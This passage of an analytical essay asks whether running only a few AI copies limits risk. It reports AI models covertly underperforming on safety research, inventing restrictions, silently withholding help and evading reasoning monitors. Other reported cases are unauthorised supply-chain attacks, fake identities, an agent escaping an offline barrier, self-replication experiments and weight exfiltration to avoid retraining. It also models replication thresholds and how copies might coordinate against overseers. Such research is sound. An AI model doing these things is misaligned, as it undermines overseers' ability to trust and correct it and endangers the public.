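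The natural reply is that people would have AIs too. If those AIs did what their owners intended, citizens could use them to follow what governments were doing and to organise against institutions that had stopped serving them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) partly supports this, arguing that an aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that fast progress would create. But it also argues that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only beforehand, and that the speed of human thinking would still limit how quickly good decisions could be made. AIs would therefore help people most if people also used their votes while institutions still depended on them.

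In a world with only fifty copies, none of this has really begun, because governments and companies still depend on human labour for almost everything. People are much less protected in a world with many mediocre AIs, however slowly those AIs improve.

A few copies could have wide influence if many people acted on what they produced. One copy that drafts a country's budget each year could affect more people than a million copies that answer customers' emails. The number of decisions that people no longer make for themselves may therefore be a better measure of this danger than the number of copies.

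### Dangers that depend on ability or position

Some of the worst things an AI could do would take very few copies. They differ in what else they require, so having only a few AIs helps more against some than others.

**Biological weapons.** To help make a biological weapon, an AI would need expert knowledge, the ability to solve practical problems as they came up, and a person or laboratory to do the physical work. One copy of the AI could supply the advice. OpenAI rates its current flagship as High for biological and chemical capabilities, one step below its top rating of Critical. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating but was not sure.

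The danger of misuse depends more on the number of people with access than on the number of copies. A million copies that only chemists at one company can use are probably less dangerous than a single copy open to anybody with a credit card. If there were few copies, there would probably be few users, and the developer could vet them and read their conversations. An AI looking for a willing helper would also have fewer people to choose from. A high price per copy would not stop a determined group, which could pay for one.

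A pandemic alone wouldn't give an AI control of anything. Power stations and chip factories need people, and an AI that killed most people would soon lose its electricity unless it had machines to replace them. Fifty copies would therefore gain more from threatening to use a biological weapon than from using one. This reasoning doesn't apply if the copies are helping a person who simply wants to cause deaths.

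**Severe cyberattacks.** To do serious damage, an AI would need tools, an internet connection, and the ability to find unknown software weaknesses and combine them into a working attack. OpenAI announced on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's critical level for cybersecurity. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this means that the model, with suitable tools and access, could discover new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without a person guiding each step.

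The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how often models would launch unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which the model puts malicious code into software that other people would then install. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested less. Astra sometimes carried on after being told that the target was out of bounds. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during the tests, and AISI noted that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation.

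A supply-chain attack especially suits a small number of AI copies, because they need to succeed only once and the victims then install the malicious code themselves when they update their software. Keeping a country's hospitals and power grid out of action for weeks is harder, since thousands of engineers would be restoring systems while the attackers tried to break them again. A few copies, each only as able as one of those engineers, would fail. They would also search for weaknesses more slowly than many copies, which could divide up the work.

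Two incidents in 2026 involved very different numbers of agents. OpenAI said that more than 1,000 agents were involved in an incident targeting Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Fewer might have been enough. OpenAI investigated the incident with the security company CrowdStrike and then tightened the safeguards on its research systems. On 20 September, a single agent that was still in training and supposed to be offline used a weakness in the internet's address system to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. This was far less serious than a severe attack, but it shows that a single agent can get past a barrier meant to keep it offline.

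To win over key officials, an AI would need regular contact with them, a good sense of what each of them wants or fears, and a reason for them to trust it. Karnofsky listed manipulation, blackmail, honest offers, and threats against politicians or the heads of AI companies among the possible methods. In a small example of deception from AISI's tests, Astra sometimes invented identities and posted from fake accounts to mislead software developers.

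Important decisions often rest with a handful of people, so a few copies of a system might be enough to talk to all of them. But the copies would need access to those people, and a small population is less likely to have it unless someone grants it deliberately. A government with only a few advanced systems might well do so, since it would probably use them for defence, intelligence and economic policy, where ministers would talk to them every day. If the government had only one model, ministers could not ask a rival model for a second opinion, as they could with many competing systems. They would have to rely on human advisers, who might find it hard to disagree with a system that was usually right.

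Secrecy is harder when only a few copies of a system are running. Officials could record every conversation with a dozen copies, and investigators could read the records. But the records would be useful only if somebody could recognise manipulation in advice that was mostly good.

### Corrupting safety research

An AI that does safety research could make a dangerous model look safe, or a promising method look useless, with a few subtle mistakes. The blogger thezvi explains in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that this would be worse than most misbehaviour because a misaligned model could ensure that its successor was misaligned too, and the problem could grow with each generation.

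In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study prompted by complaints from staff. In August, researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary prerequisites to safety work, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One project to test whether models sabotage their work made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to a different model.

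To check this, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

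The obvious explanation was that Astra had refused some of the safety tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report by a Chinese technology news site, gives the results of removing runs step by step:

| Runs included | Gap between framings (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where the written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
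| Also without runs where the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The gap occurred mostly in runs where Astra had expressed some ethical doubt, even briefly, but had not said it had decided to do less. The doubt may not have caused the poor work. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits OpenAI's favoured explanation, that the model was too cautious. Much safety research looks like misbehaviour because, for example, testing monitors requires training a model to evade them.

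OpenAI also looked at its employees' everyday use of the model. In 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests, Astra's written reasoning showed that it had decided to withhold help without telling the user. In one case it left out a fix that might have helped an experiment on evading monitors, and did not mention this. In another it dropped part of a data set and decided not to tell the user. The true rates may be higher, since these figures count only decisions that Astra wrote down.

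The study shows that a widely used model did worse work on safety research than on matched tasks, and that OpenAI's misalignment monitors mostly missed this, but it doesn't show that the model was plotting. OpenAI searched a large amount of Astra's reasoning and found no evidence that it was hiding its abilities, trying to influence whether OpenAI released it, or strategically obstructing safety research, though OpenAI could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the model was just uncomfortable with training other models to misbehave. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would have told the user it did not want to help. Nanda seems right, but it still matters whether the model was uncomfortable or scheming, because discomfort with this work would give it no reason to act against people in other situations.

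Whatever caused the behaviour, it did not require copies to cooperate. The tendency was in the model's weights, so any copy that worked on safety could show it, and one copy was enough to delay a project for days.

With few copies, people could redo more of the work by hand, but rare behaviour would be harder to measure. To distinguish a rate of 0.25% from one of 0.11% with ordinary statistical confidence, a developer would need roughly 14,000 requests of each kind. If fifty copies handled ten requests each per day, collecting both sets would take nearly two months. Having few models would be worse still, because staff found the problem partly by switching to another model and comparing. A developer with only one advanced model could not do that, and might decide that the research was just difficult.

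A few copies of an AI could also corrupt the training of its successor if they had access to the training data, the code, or the graders (the systems that score a model's answers during training). OpenAI's attempts to explain Astra's behaviour suggest that a small change might be enough. The gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning, when a model learns from scores, and grew to six points by the end. OpenAI found that one grader, on certain tests, scored covert underperformance higher than open refusal or full effort. It also found one data set that made the model more likely to invent restrictions, and the gap disappeared when it subtracted that data set's effect from the finished weights. OpenAI did not establish that either was the cause. But if one faulty grader or data set can plausibly have such an effect by accident, an AI that writes graders would not need many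 copies to do it deliberately.

In a slow world, successors would arrive less often and people would have longer to check what went into each one, however many copies were running. But a flaw that got through would stay in use for longer, and if there were only a few models it might be in all of them. Developers are already giving models more of the work of building successors. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. thezvi reports that the model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it describes its work, and better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

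### Whether quality can replace quantity

All these comparisons hold each copy's ability fixed. An older argument is that one system could be enough if it were far more able than any person. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, such a system might improve its own design, break into software around the world, manipulate people, make money and develop cheap weapons that no army could resist. It would plan well enough never to attempt a takeover that people could detect and stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, thought that a small and obscure AI might reach this point very suddenly. Hanson debated Yudkowsky for years, and in his summary of the fear, an AI that few people had heard of takes over the world after one weekend.

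Hanson's objection was that innovation rarely works like this. Most of it has come in small steps, spread over many industries and places, and even the largest breakthroughs have eventually benefited most of the world. If AI follows that pattern, a single system won't get far ahead of everyone else. The evidence from 2026 is inconclusive. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was a leap, but it took both a better model and 10,000 copies of it, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

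A single better system can substitute for many ordinary copies. Suppose that each of N ordinary copies has a probability p of stealing one server, while the better system has a probability q of stealing C servers at once. On average, the copies steal Np servers and the better system steals Cq, so the copies steal more when N is greater than Cq/p. If p is 1%, q is 50% and C is 1,000, it takes 50,000 ordinary copies to match the better system.

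The averages hide a difference that matters for takeover. Suppose that an AI needs all 1,000 servers for its plan to work. The single system has an even chance of getting them. The 50,000 copies will almost certainly get about 500, and they would need well over 100,000 copies to reach 1,000 reliably. If the plan needs only 300 servers, the crowd is almost sure to succeed and the single system still has an even chance. The crowd would also make tens of thousands of failed attempts, which somebody would surely notice. (The calculation assumes that the copies succeed or fail independently. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a real crowd would be less predictable.)

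A few highly capable systems can best replace many weaker ones when a plan depends on one difficult step, such as finding a flaw in a widely used program or persuading one general. On such a step, one excellent attempt may be worth more than a hundred mediocre ones.

One brilliant system is a poor substitute for many when the work has to happen in many places at once. Running an economy, occupying territory and repairing power lines all take many workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science far more than drug development or high-energy physics, where researchers have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. One brilliant system would have to wait for them too. To keep power after seizing it, a system would have to either depend on people who could change their minds or make more copies of itself.

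Even so, a limit on copies is not a reliable safeguard while abilities are rising. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year, and that better algorithms make that computing power about three times as effective each year. Improvements made after the main training run add perhaps another factor of three. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing training compute more than 30-fold every year. A developer that kept to fifty copies would soon be running fifty much more capable systems. AISI's results point the same way, since the share of simulated runs that ended in an attack rose more than fourfold between two OpenAI models with no relevant change in the number of copies. Limiting copies protects best when abilities are also growing slowly.

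The table compares the dangers, assuming each copy is roughly as capable as a human expert unless noted otherwise. The entries are inferences from the arguments and evidence above, and the numbers are rough.

| Danger | Copies needed | Breadth of deployment needed | Ability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by weight of numbers | Hundreds of thousands or more | Wide, or control of a great many chips | About human level |
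| Gradual loss of human influence | Probably millions, or fewer if many institutions follow the same advice | Very wide, across business and government | Good enough to replace people cheaply |
| Help with a biological weapon | One | One dangerous user with access to a laboratory | Expert biology and practical problem-solving |
| Severe cyberattack | One for a break-in, probably far more to keep systems down | Narrow, with tools and an internet connection | Expert hacking with little human guidance |
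| Winning over key officials | A few | Narrow, but in regular contact with the right people | Strong persuasion and political judgement |
| Corrupting safety research | One or a few | One developer's safety team | Good enough to do the research and hide flaws in it |
| Corrupting a successor's training | One or a few | Access to one developer's training data, graders or code | Good enough to make changes that pass the developer's checks |
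| Takeover by one far more able system | One at first, probably many later | Narrow, with some way to act on the outside world | Far above any human |

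## Whether a few systems could turn themselves into many

Having only a few AI systems is reassuring as long as they can't multiply. AI systems are software, so anyone with enough hardware can copy them. If fifty copies could turn themselves into fifty thousand, most of the dangers that depend on large numbers would return.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, make a version of this objection on the companion site to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, they doubt that an AI would need a civilisation behind it to threaten ours, because it could be far more capable than any person. If it did need one, they argue, it could have one quickly. Raising and training a person takes decades, but a developer with one trained AI can immediately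 make as many copies as its computers can run. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025, soon after its release. They therefore expect that once a million copies of an AI would be enough to take over, a million copies will soon be running.

This is persuasive as a forecast of ordinary commercial development. OpenAI had some 10,000 copies of a new model at work within days of starting to train it. But developers choose to make these copies. If a developer has decided to run only fifty, the danger is that the fifty make more copies of themselves without permission. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly discuss this danger for a superintelligence, which could use our computers, factories and laboratories until it could build its own. Whether fifty copies about as able as human experts could multiply in this way is a separate question.

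Crawley and Tanaka address this question more directly in their theory of agent populations, on which they base their proposal of population pacing. They list several ways AI agents could increase their numbers. Agents could steal access to an AI service and run more agents on it. They could break into other people's computers and run a model whose weights are public on them, or move their own weights out of the developer's systems and start copies elsewhere. They could also recruit agents that are already running.

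### Growth without cooperation

Suppose that N copies are running without permission, and that each tries to add more. An attempt takes a period of average length τ (tau). Three other quantities determine what happens:

- q is the chance that one copy's attempt succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of new copies that a success adds.
- μ (mu) is the fraction of existing copies that disappear during the period, because their computing budget runs out, their stolen access expires or somebody shuts them down.

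In each period the population gains κqN copies on average and loses μN, so

change in N per period = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q, each copy's chance of success per period, is greater than μ/κ, and shrinks if q is smaller. Here μ is the share of copies lost per period and κ is the number of copies each success adds. If 40% of copies are lost each period and each success adds two, the threshold is 0.4 ÷ 2, or 20%. If each copy succeeds only 10% of the time, a hundred copies gain 20 and lose 40, while a million gain 200,000 and lose 400,000, so both populations shrink by a fifth.

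The population grows if the average copy makes more than one new copy before it disappears. Epidemiologists use the same test for whether a disease will spread. If the copies don't cooperate, the size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows, so keeping numbers small gives no lasting protection. A single copy above the threshold could start a growing population, unless it happened to be shut down first.

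### How cooperation creates a threshold

Some animals do worse when there are few of them. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In a strong Allee effect, the disadvantage is severe enough that a population below a certain size dies out while a larger one grows.

Crawley and Tanaka get the same result for AI by supposing that all N copies work on one shared attempt. They picture the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Going one step deeper multiplies the number of paths by B, so each further step costs more work than all the steps before it. They also assume that each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that were still failing, at a rate ρ (rho). Finally, they assume that N copies do N times as much useful work as one, because they explore different branches and share what they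 find. Together these assumptions give the chance that the shared attempt succeeds:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here N_ref is the number of copies in a completed test, and p_ref is the success rate in that test. The exponent β (beta) equals ρ divided by the natural logarithm of B, and measures how much the copies gain by collaborating. If β is 0.035, doubling the number of copies removes about 2.4% of the remaining failures.

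A successful attempt adds κ new copies for every existing one, so the change per period is N(κp(N) − μ). The population still grows only when the chance of success exceeds μ/κ. But this chance now rises with N, so a population that is too small to grow might do so if it were larger. The size at which growth begins is the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) ÷ (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 copies and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. Growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. The fraction in the formula is 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or 1.125. Raising 1.125 to the power of 1/0.035 (about 28.6) gives 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical population of about 463.

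The table applies their example to populations of different sizes. They give only the ratio of losses to gains, so the last column uses the earlier figures of two new copies per existing copy after a success and 40% of copies lost in each period.

| Copies cooperating | Chance that a shared attempt succeeds | Average change per period |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −20% |
| 50 | 13.5% | −13% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
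| 10,000 | 28% | +16% |
| 200,000 | 35% | +31% |

### What the threshold means for a few copies

Fifty copies would shrink to about 25 in five periods, and the decline would speed up as they lost one another's help. Ten thousand copies of the same model, with the same tools and facing the same defences, would grow in number. A developer that saw 16 copies fail in a test would therefore have learned little about how 10,000 would do.

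This is the best theoretical case for keeping numbers small, but it depends on how capable each copy is. Suppose that the developer tests one copy at a time, and that growth still needs a 20% chance of success with β at 0.035. If a lone copy succeeds 5% of the time, the critical population is about 136. At 10% it is 29, at 15% it is six, and at 20% a single copy is enough. A developer that always ran fifty copies would therefore be well below the threshold with a 5% model and above it with a 10% model. A fixed limit on copies would protect people only until the model improved by a few percentage points on this task.

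The equations also describe only averages, and a small group could be lucky. With the figures in the table, sixteen copies that succeeded four times in a row would number more than 700, well past the critical population. The chance of this is about 1 in 2,600 for one group, but the chance that it happens at least once rises if many groups try or if one group can start again after each failure.

### Tests of self-replication

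All of this depends on whether an AI can set up a working copy of an AI system on a new machine. AISI's RepliBench tests this by breaking replication into smaller tasks, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025 two models were above 60%.

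AISI nevertheless thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. They were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. Tests of separate tasks also overstate how well a model can replicate from start to finish. If replication took four steps and a model had a 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

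Researchers at Palisade Research, a safety group based in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, instructed models to break into a deliberately weak server, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto it, and get the new copy running. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Models often refused, so the success rate depends on whether refusals count:

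| Model doing the copying | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 33% | 27% |

The Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because they have no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, it therefore produced another copy of a weaker system. A frontier model that spread this way would gain less capable helpers that might not share its aims.

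The copies could make further copies, though less reliably. The larger Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, with each step beginning from a machine that an earlier copy had set up. The targets differed at each step, which may explain part of the decline. In one run outside the laboratory's servers, the smaller Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, after a single initial instruction.

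These targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had one planted weakness and no monitoring, and the models did not have to work out which machine to attack. Each also had the expensive chips needed to run a copy, which few servers on the open internet have. Air and colleagues thought finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle in practice, but they did not test it.

Later experiments at Anthropic tested whether an AI could replicate itself without expensive chips, using cheap household devices such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). One small model got itself or another model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Small models could already do many of the separate steps of replication, but made mistakes when combining them. A much larger model, GLM-5.2,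 could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and thought a self-replicating small model might be possible soon after. The number of copies might double every few days, and there would be no central place to shut them off.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives details that make the result less alarming. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials, and seven machines in the other. But it ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model on the machines, because its own weights take up more than a terabyte. Fifteen television boxes working together ran a mid-sized model at only 0.39 tokens a second, or about one word every three or four seconds. It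 would take roughly 1,500 such boxes to produce text as fast as one of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents. Copies running on such devices might be hard to remove, but they would do very little work.

These experiments tested what models could do when told to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied what 21 models did without being told to. In one setting, an agent had to keep an online service fast as demand rose and fell, and could start more copies of the service, which also ran the agent itself. Over ten trials each, Qwen-2.5-72B started 66 copies and exceeded the number needed every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 and never exceeded it. Both models replicated successfully in every trial, so their success rates did not show this difference. More than half of the models had a marked tendency to start more copies than needed.

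Adding capacity to an overloaded service is normal engineering, and adding too much is quite different from trying to escape. The result matters more for a developer that believes it is running only fifty copies, because an agent with permission to start others could raise that number without any hostile aim. Instructions alone may not prevent this. When Zhang and colleagues told agents not to use the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini went from replicating in 90% of trials to replicating in 20%, but one of the Qwen models still replicated in 90%.

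There is less evidence of models trying to copy themselves in order to survive. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, the agents did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, an older model, copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials, against a comparison rate of 0.5%, but only after researchers had trained it on documents describing a plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. So the tendency can appear under particular conditions, and a developer with few copies would have fewer chances to discover them.

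### How far to trust the critical population

Nobody has measured β at any scale for adding copies, the ability that matters here. The closest public data come from tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with one, four and 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to the results at five levels of reasoning effort. β was between 0.025 and 0.069 on a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws, and between 0.113 and 0.328 on a test of difficult web searches. Putting these values into the example above, with everything else the same, gives critical populations from about 1,800 down to 23. Fifty copies could therefore be far too few to grow or more than enough, depending on β.

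Each of these fits uses only three points, and many other curves would pass close to those points. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the theory is consistent with the data. They also cite a study that found roughly logarithmic gains with up to 1,024 agents, but its task was reproducing software.

The formula probably overstates how much extra copies help with some tasks. It implies that 587 copies could sustain growth even if a lone copy never succeeded, because it treats every failure as one that more searching would solve. But a bank's identity check may require a real person with a passport, and adding more agents would not help if none of them could meet that requirement.

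**Cooperation may be less efficient than the theory assumes.** In the GPT-5.6 Sol tests, 16 agents produced only about four and a half to seven times as much text as one, a sign that useful work may grow more slowly than numbers. Crawley and Tanaka recalculated their example under several conditions:

| How useful work grows with numbers | Critical population |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of copies | 463 |
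| More slowly, as numbers to the power of 0.72 | 1,714 |
| Levels off, for instance because one controller has to check everything | 550, or none if β is below about 0.026 |
| Rises and then falls as copies get in one another's way | Growth only between 761 and 2,610 copies, or none if β is below about 0.033 |

These changes all raise the threshold or remove growth, so they make both small and large populations look safer. If copies get in one another's way, a population of 10,000 would shrink, though Crawley and Tanaka point out that agents could avoid this by leaving some copies idle or splitting into independent groups.

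**Losses might rise with numbers.** The theory assumes that each copy is equally likely to disappear however many there are, but a larger population should be easier to notice. The critical population is very sensitive to the loss rate. In the example, it would rise from 463 to about 21,000 if the share of copies lost in each period rose from 40% to 60%, and drop to 82 if that share fell to 30%.

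The evidence on detection is mixed. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine to swinging a ball and chain in a china shop. Air and colleagues had already addressed this kind of objection. They noted that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, that their agents moved the files in several ways, and that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical company takes 10 days to detect an intruder. If half of all copies survived for 10 days and each made one attempt an hour, then even a success rate of 6%, which the larger Qwen model had at the third step, would give about 20 new copies per copy before it disappeared, far more than the one needed for growth. No such outbreak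 has occurred, which suggests that suitable targets are hard to find or that nobody has seriously tried.

A system with only a few copies would also tend to lose them all at once. If a developer finds one of its fifty copies running where it shouldn't be, it can stop all fifty the same day. Stopping a population spread over thousands of machines owned by other people would take much longer.

**The number of copies depends on the supply of vulnerable targets.** Palisade built a simulator that applies the success rates from its tests to an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Claude Opus grew to 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Palisade calls this an upper limit. Real targets would run out, or get harder to hack as defenders fixed the easy ones, so growth would slow. But a shortage of targets would mostly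 limit how large the population could become, and would do little to stop fifty copies from becoming five hundred.

For a small group, the more important part of the same assumption is that a successful attempt adds copies in proportion to the size of the group, so 16 copies gain 32 while 10,000 gain 20,000. That fits a break-in after which every copy can set up others in parallel, but not the takeover of a single computing cluster with room for a thousand copies. Sixteen copies with a 10% chance of taking over such a cluster in each period would gain 100 copies per period on average and lose about six. There would then be no critical population, and the group would tend to grow until it levelled off at about 500. Crawley and Tanaka allow gains per copy to change with the size of the group, but they do not work through a case like this one, which seems more realistic for a few capable systems.

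How much a system could gain by copying itself depends on how much computing power each copy needs. A copy that uses 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 500 H100s, so it could not hide on a stranger's server, and few places in the world could run it. Self-copying is a much bigger worry if each copy needs little computing power and there is a compute overhang, because the building that houses the fifty systems may then also have enough hardware to run a million.

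The developer's own data centre is the most worrying target because the chips, the weights and the software for running them are already there. Nobody has to move a terabyte across the internet, and one more copy of the company's model would look normal. Matthew Gray, a researcher at MIRI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in a place already built to run powerful models, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian account of the article. Elsewhere, an AI would have to keep finding and paying for servers, which still stops current systems from lasting long. In its own data centre, though, the developer has the advantage of being able to cut the power.

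## How AI systems might act together, in small and large numbers

A group of AI copies has a critical population only if its members cooperate, and it is not obvious that they would. A single system can act without partners, and copies of one model may make the same choice without communicating. But models with different aims have to bargain, and each of them can betray the others.

### What each kind of group needs

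A lone system that tries to deceive its developer has no other systems to persuade and sends no messages that a monitor could intercept. It has no accomplice who might expose it, but also none who could cover for it or continue its plan if the developer shuts it down. A copy that directs its own sub-agents still counts as acting alone, as long as they simply follow its instructions.

Copies that run one at a time can still act together. When one uses up its budget, the developer starts another to finish the job. If the first can leave notes for the second, the two can pursue a plan that neither has time to complete alone. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent whose budget was running low passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task. The newer agent went on to direct hundreds of others.

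Copies of one model may be able to coordinate without communicating. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station without their phones might both go to the big clock, because each expects the other to think of it. Copies of a model are better placed to do this, since each can predict what the other will do by working out what it would do itself. Even if a developer cut every channel between them, they might still pick the same moment to misbehave.

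This works best when the copies are in similar situations. A copy checking invoices and a copy writing software see different information. Developers also usually build some randomness into a model's output, so two copies can give different answers even to the same question.

Models with different aims have much less to rely on when they try to cooperate than models with the same aims. They need a way to communicate, something to offer each other, and a reason to expect that the other will keep the agreement.

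### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose that n AI systems know of a plot and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Likewise, if each system independently has a 10% chance of having the aims its developers intended, the chance that none does is 0.9ⁿ.

| Independent systems | Chance that at least one exposes the plot | Chance that none is aligned |
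|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 14% | 73% |
| 5 | 23% | 59% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.5% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Under 0.01% |

If the systems are copies that always make the same choice, the first row applies no matter how many there are, so a hundred copies are no more likely than one to expose the plot.

Most real groups would fall in between. Suppose a developer thinks its hundred systems are equally likely to choose independently or to all choose alike. The chance of exposure is then the average of 99% and 5%, or about 52%, and adding thousands more systems would hardly raise it. With five systems, the chance is about 14%. Doubts about independence therefore matter most to a developer relying on large numbers, since one with five systems has little of this protection to lose.

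For copies of one model, the chance that a plot is exposed depends a lot on what the 5% describes. It might describe uncertainty about the weights, so that 5% of the models a developer could have trained would always expose plots and the rest never would. All the copies would then behave the same way. Or it might mean that the model exposes 5% of the plots it learns of. The copies would then be close to independent, and a conspiracy of a hundred would very likely be exposed even though their weights are identical.

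Secrecy also depends on how many systems know about the plot, which may be far fewer than the number running. Among a hundred systems, a plotter could choose to approach only the four it trusted most. It would still have to hide from the other 95, which might notice something by accident.

### Whether many different AIs are safer

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a world with many superintelligent AIs would probably be safer than a world with one. If each AI has a 10% chance of being on humanity's side, then so does a single AI that defeats all the others, whereas about a tenth of a large and varied population would almost certainly be on humanity's side. People would then have advocates, and they could also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do in international politics.

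However, rival AIs might fight long, destructive wars that kill human bystanders, even if many of the AIs are aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's view therefore depends on lasting conflict being rare, and they hold it tentatively.

The argument is much weaker for a few AIs. With three independent systems, there is a 73% chance that people have no ally among them. If they have one, it may be outnumbered two to one.

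A handful of AIs may also not stay a handful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first AI that attacks its rivals as soon as it can, and a second that prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first wins outright if

attack time < lag time + defence time

where the lag is how much later the second AI starts. Suppose that an attack takes six days to prepare and a defence takes three. If the second AI starts two days behind, its defence is ready on day five and both survive. If it starts two months behind, it loses. The time both AIs take to become capable cancels out, so slow development on its own changes nothing in the model. But slow development with few developers could well mean longer gaps between them, which would favour a single winner. (Attacks by barely capable AIs might also take much longer to prepare, which would help the second AI.)

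The whole argument assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. Some alignment researchers doubt this and expect homogeneity, meaning that AIs built in similar ways will fail in similar ways. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use an existing model rather than train their own. Those that do train their own will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed run is expensive. Developers will also use current models to help build new ones, which may pass on the same flaws. Reckless newcomers may eventually be able to afford the training, but the leading systems should be far ahead of theirs by then.

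If this is right, aligned and misaligned AIs would rarely exist at the same time, so people could not count on aligned AIs to restrain misaligned ones. Misaligned AIs could also easily cooperate with each other, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the first advanced system was aligned.

Advanced AI systems might be alike in some ways but not others. Developers may use the same algorithms but fine-tune their models on different data for different jobs, and alignment may depend on the fine-tuning. Supporters of the homogeneity argument reply that once a model is general enough to do all these jobs, fine-tuning mostly determines which job it does and leaves its aims unchanged. Critics add that people are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate, and that even identical systems could come into conflict if each wanted things for itself. Developers can also learn from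 one model's failures before they train the next.

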